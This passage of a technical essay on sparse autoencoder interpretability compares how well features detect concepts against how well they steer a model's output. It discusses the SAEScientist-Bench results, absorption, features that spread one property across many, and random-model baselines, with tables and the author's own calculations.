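The steering part of SAEScientist-Bench tests whether a push along $d_i$ changes what the model writes. Gemma answers 20 ordinary instructions, such as explaining gravity to a ten-year-old, in three conditions: unchanged, with $\alpha d_i$ added at every token, and with a random vector of the same length added. GPT-4o then rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer shows the concept, without knowing which condition produced it. If $T_f$, $T_{\mathrm{base}}$ and $T_{\mathrm{random}}$ are the average ratings, the score is

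$$\text{Steering} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{T_f - \max(T_{\mathrm{base}},\, T_{\mathrm{random}})}{4}\right)$$

The best agent on this measure, Grok 4.6, scores 31.47, while the reference features score 57.75. On the Activation score, the best agent is only six points behind the reference features. Even the reference features, which separate the texts almost perfectly, produce little more than half of the possible steering effect.

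For Portuguese, the ten agents and the benchmark chose six features in total. Tan and colleagues report the steering scores and the first three AUROCs, and the author calculated the other AUROCs.

| Feature | AUROC on the evaluation texts | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| 49607 (Sol) | 1.000 | 88.75 |
| 41424 (reference) | 1.000 | 85.00 |
| 27283 (Opus 4.8) | 0.958 | 84.38 |
| 68458 (three agents) | 0.729 | 0 |
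| 114418 (Opus 5) | 0.708 | 0 |
| 84579 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | about 0.70 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues take the steering results of zero as evidence that a feature can correlate with a concept without influencing the output. But the three features with those results also separate the texts poorly, so none of them passes the activation test but fails to steer.

Feature 49607 ranked about 643rd on Portuguese sentences but steers slightly better than the reference feature. This is possible because steering does not use natural activation levels. Tan and colleagues added 160 times the feature's direction, while its activation on the evaluation texts never exceeded 10.0, a sixteenth of that amount (author's calculation). The steering result therefore shows what the direction can do when amplified, but does not measure how much it contributes when the model reads Portuguese.

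Steering can change the model's output even when the feature's steering score is zero. With feature 68458, the model kept answering in English, but its sentences lost words and parts of words. The steering strength was also only 80. The benchmark tries several strengths on five other prompts and picks the smallest if they all work equally well, so a feature that produces no Portuguese at any strength may be steered only weakly in the final test.

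### The real estate features

The task on real estate listings separates the two measures more clearly.

| Feature | AUROC | Steering effect (maximum 1) | Instruction followed (0–4) | Broken outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27182 (reference) | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.5 | not reported |
| 84434 (Kimi K3) | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 17219 (Sol, Grok 4.6) | 0.917 | 0.900 | 1.1 | 32.5% |

The reference feature separates listings from controls perfectly but has less than half the steering effect of feature 17219, which separates them less well. Part of this difference in effect may arise because the benchmark tuned the steering strength for the agents' features but kept it fixed for the reference feature.

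Feature 84434 separates the texts better than 17219 and has a slightly larger effect, but it breaks more outputs. With two ratings for each of 20 answers, the percentages correspond to 21 and 13 ratings out of 40, a difference of about four answers (author's calculation). Tan and colleagues do not give the steering strengths for this task, and stronger steering with 84434 could account for the difference. Both features made the model largely ignore the instruction.

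Results elsewhere in the benchmark also suggest that steering is the harder test. On 13 tasks, every agent chose something other than the reference feature at least once. Depending on the agent, those choices had an average steering effect of 0.10 to 0.20, and 21% to 32% of the rated outputs were broken.

### Better labels, better steering?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, looked for a general relationship. They trained 90 SAEs for three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each SAE two scores:

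- For interpretability, a language model labelled 1,000 features from examples and predicted which other texts activate them. The score is the share of correct predictions.
- For steering, the researchers tested 100 of these features on ten instructions, using five to choose the strength and five to measure the result. A language model rated how well each answer expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating pulls it down sharply.

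They compared the scores with Kendall's rank coefficient. If the two scores agree on which SAE is better in $C$ of the pairs and disagree in $D$, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Across the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the coefficient was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). The two scores therefore ranked about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected if they were unrelated (author's calculation). The coefficient was highest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and slightly negative in the two least sparse groups, though each group had only 15 SAEs.

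Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. This raised the steering score by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation between steering score and interpretability fell to about zero.

This is evidence against using a label's score to choose features for steering. It is weaker evidence about contrastive probes, because the interpretability score measures how well labels predict activations and does not depend on matched controls. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether the better-labelled features within one SAE steer better than the rest.

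### Steering one concept and changing others

A feature may respond to only one concept and still affect several when someone steers with it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies this using sentences generated by a grammar that sets voice, tense, sentiment and domain separately. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The researchers can also choose how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together.

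They trained several types of SAE on up to 382,884 of these sentences, for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By standard measures of activation, most features responded to a single concept. Detection worsened for most methods once the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5.

For steering, the researchers picked the most influential feature for each value of a concept, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest activation. Classifiers on the model's last layer measured the change in the probability of every value. The selectivity of the feature for value $i$ is

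$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta \log p(z_i)|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta \log p(z_j)|}$$

where the sum covers the values of the other three concepts. A feature that affects all values equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, if each value counts separately (author's calculation).

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.62 across the SAEs, and most averages were close to 0.3. At 0.25, with eight unrelated values, each of those values changes on average half as much as the target (author's calculation). A few features scored much higher, up to 2.74. Selectivity was not generally worse when the correlation in the training data was 0.9 than when it was 0.1, so that correlation does not explain why the unrelated values change.

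When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the features did not interfere with one another. Each feature has its own direction, but that direction affects several concepts in later layers.

These sentences are much simpler than ordinary text and vary in only four properties. The researchers also chose the steering features by their influence on the output, not by how well the features detect a concept. The feature that best detects past tense may therefore differ from the one they used to steer the model towards past tense, and some of the contrast between clean detection and messy steering may come from comparing different features.

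### Why steering does not settle the label

A feature labelled "reflection" may not represent reflection even if amplifying it makes the model reflect more, as Ma and colleagues explain. A feature that detects the word "wait" can also make the model write "wait" more often when amplified. The answers then sound more hesitant, and might even improve if the model checks its work after writing the word. A useful comparison would insert "wait" into the unsteered model's answers as often as the steered model writes it. If that has the same effect, the word is enough to explain the steering result.

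The clinical feature chosen by GLM-5.2 has the same ambiguity. In the activation test, it fired strongly on a patient history without symptoms, which suggested the label "clinical notes". When steered with this feature and asked to introduce itself, Gemma described itself as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure, diabetes and worsening shortness of breath. This answer fits the label "symptoms", but it also fits "clinical notes", since clinical notes typically include symptoms. Only a text that has one without the other, like the accountant's history, can distinguish the two labels.

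Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering test with the top three candidate reasoning features at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. For each feature, they added twice its highest activation on the reasoning texts. Without steering, the model answered 26.7% of the AIME problems and 37.9% of the GPQA questions correctly. The table gives its accuracy with steering.

| Steered feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
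| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% (unchanged) | 33.3% |

The first two features reduce accuracy on the science questions by 24 and 18 points, although the paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal. No feature improves either result. This does not show that the features are unrelated to reasoning, because steering this strongly can damage answers whatever the direction represents. The test covers only one layer and one strength, and does not include a random direction for comparison. The results also don't contradict the gains that Galichin and colleagues reported, which came from other features in another model.

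### When a more specific feature fires instead

A failed test is as easy to over-interpret as a passed one. A feature may miss a text because of absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues traced to the sparsity penalty in SAE training in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

It can occur whenever one property implies another. Every occurrence of the word "short" is also a word that starts with S. Suppose that the model's vector for "short" is $s + t$, where $s$ stands for "starts with S" and $t$ for everything else about the word, and that $s$ and $t$ have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE can represent this vector perfectly in two ways (author's calculation):

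| | Activation of "starts with S" | Activation of "short" | Direction of "short" | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features fire | 1 | 1 | $t$ | 2 |
| Absorption | 0 | 1.41 | $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 |

Training penalises total activation, so it favours the second way. The "starts with S" feature then fires on other words that start with S but not on "short".

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing four known features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one. They then made feature 1, present in 5% of the examples, occur only with feature 0, present in 25%. The SAE's version of feature 0 stopped activating when feature 1 was present. It never activated when feature 0 was absent, but it would miss a fifth of the examples containing feature 0 (author's calculation).

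The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE at layer 3, feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of cases it finds, is 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. Feature 1085's direction aligns only about a fifth as closely with "starts with S" as feature 6510's does, but its activation is about five times as strong, so the two contribute a similar amount of that information.

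To test whether the model uses first-letter information, the researchers gave it prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. Switching off feature 1085 on "short" reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other feature. The effect almost disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction before switching it off. The model therefore represented the first letter of "short" even though the feature for that letter was inactive.

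Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their method probably undercounts absorption, because it counts a case only when the main feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that layer the model has already copied the letter to another token.

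Even when absorption explains the miss, "starts with S" is the wrong label for a feature that doesn't fire on "short". But the miss doesn't show that the model lacks the information that "short" starts with S. When a feature misses a text, the tester should look at which other features fire there and switch them off one at a time. This check would also help with Karne's Serbian misses, where it is unknown which features fired instead.

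Splitting also divides one property between features, but a simple label can still describe each feature. At layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". A test on lowercase words alone would suggest that the first feature covers both cases. Adding capitalized words would show that it needs a narrower label. A classifier that uses both features would recover the whole property.

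### A property spread over many features

Some properties have no main feature. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, a classifier for a single concept kept improving noticeably until it could use at least ten features. Most features responded to only one concept, but each covered only part of it.

Tests of single features can badly underestimate how well a group of features detects a concept. Suppose ten features fire independently of one another, each on 30% of apologies and 1% of the controls. Each feature misses 70% of apologies and would fail a test for "apologies". Yet at least one of the ten fires on 97% of apologies and on only about 10% of the controls (author's calculation).

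This limits what we can conclude from the search for reasoning features, in which none of 248 candidates passed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning may be distributed over many features or stored in a form that no single direction captures. Their sparsity theorem predicts that an SAE will lose information spread thinly over many directions.

When a feature fails, a tester can check whether the model lacks the property or the SAE has not isolated it by running the same contrastive texts through three detectors: the best single feature, a classifier on a few features, and a classifier on the model's whole vector. If only the last one passes, the vector carries the information but the SAE has not isolated it. The test texts must use words and topics absent from the classifiers' training texts, because otherwise a classifier could pass by relying on surface cues. In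 both studies, classifiers on the whole vector outperformed single SAE features, for first letters as well as for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. If all three detectors fail, there is stronger evidence that the model lacks the property at that layer, though another layer may still contain it.

### The same test on a random model

A feature can also fit its label without being evidence of anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One random version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Another randomised these too, and a third used the models' original weights from before training. As a control,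 the researchers also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so repeats of the same token had different vectors.

A language model labelled 100 features per SAE, then used each label to judge whether the feature fires on marked tokens in a passage. For the largest model, the AUROCs of these judgements overlapped between the trained and random versions, while the control was close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the vectors of both versions with broadly similar accuracy. The gap in label scores between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

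Random models can have features with good labels because their input already has structure. If a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ contains a few active features and $D$ their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

A random model changes the directions that represent the features of its input, but the same few features are still active. It still turns "cat" into a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can find a feature for "cat", and the label "the word 'cat'" would be correct. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for why SAEs find interpretable features in random models. Their other possible explanation is that random layers make their input sparser, and the paper does not decide between the two.

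Features from the trained and random models did differ in how many tokens activated them. The researchers measured this by the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, which is low if the feature fires on only one or two. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their features mostly responded to individual words. Standard label scores did not reflect this difference because a label that names one word can predict activations very well.

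Another control for contrastive probes is to train an SAE on a random version of the model, search its dictionary in the same way, and score the best feature on the same texts. If that feature separates Portuguese from the controls as well as the original feature does, passing the test does not require anything the model learned. Common words such as "não" and "que" might be enough to separate the texts. If the random model's best feature fails, for instance because it fires equally on a list of Portuguese words, the original feature's success is more informative.

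The random model that keeps the trained embeddings is the stricter comparison, because words with similar meanings may already have similar vectors in those embeddings. A feature that does better than this baseline must depend on something the later layers learned. Heap and colleagues tested only the Pythia family and did not run contrastive probes on their random models, so we don't know how often features from random models would pass such tests.
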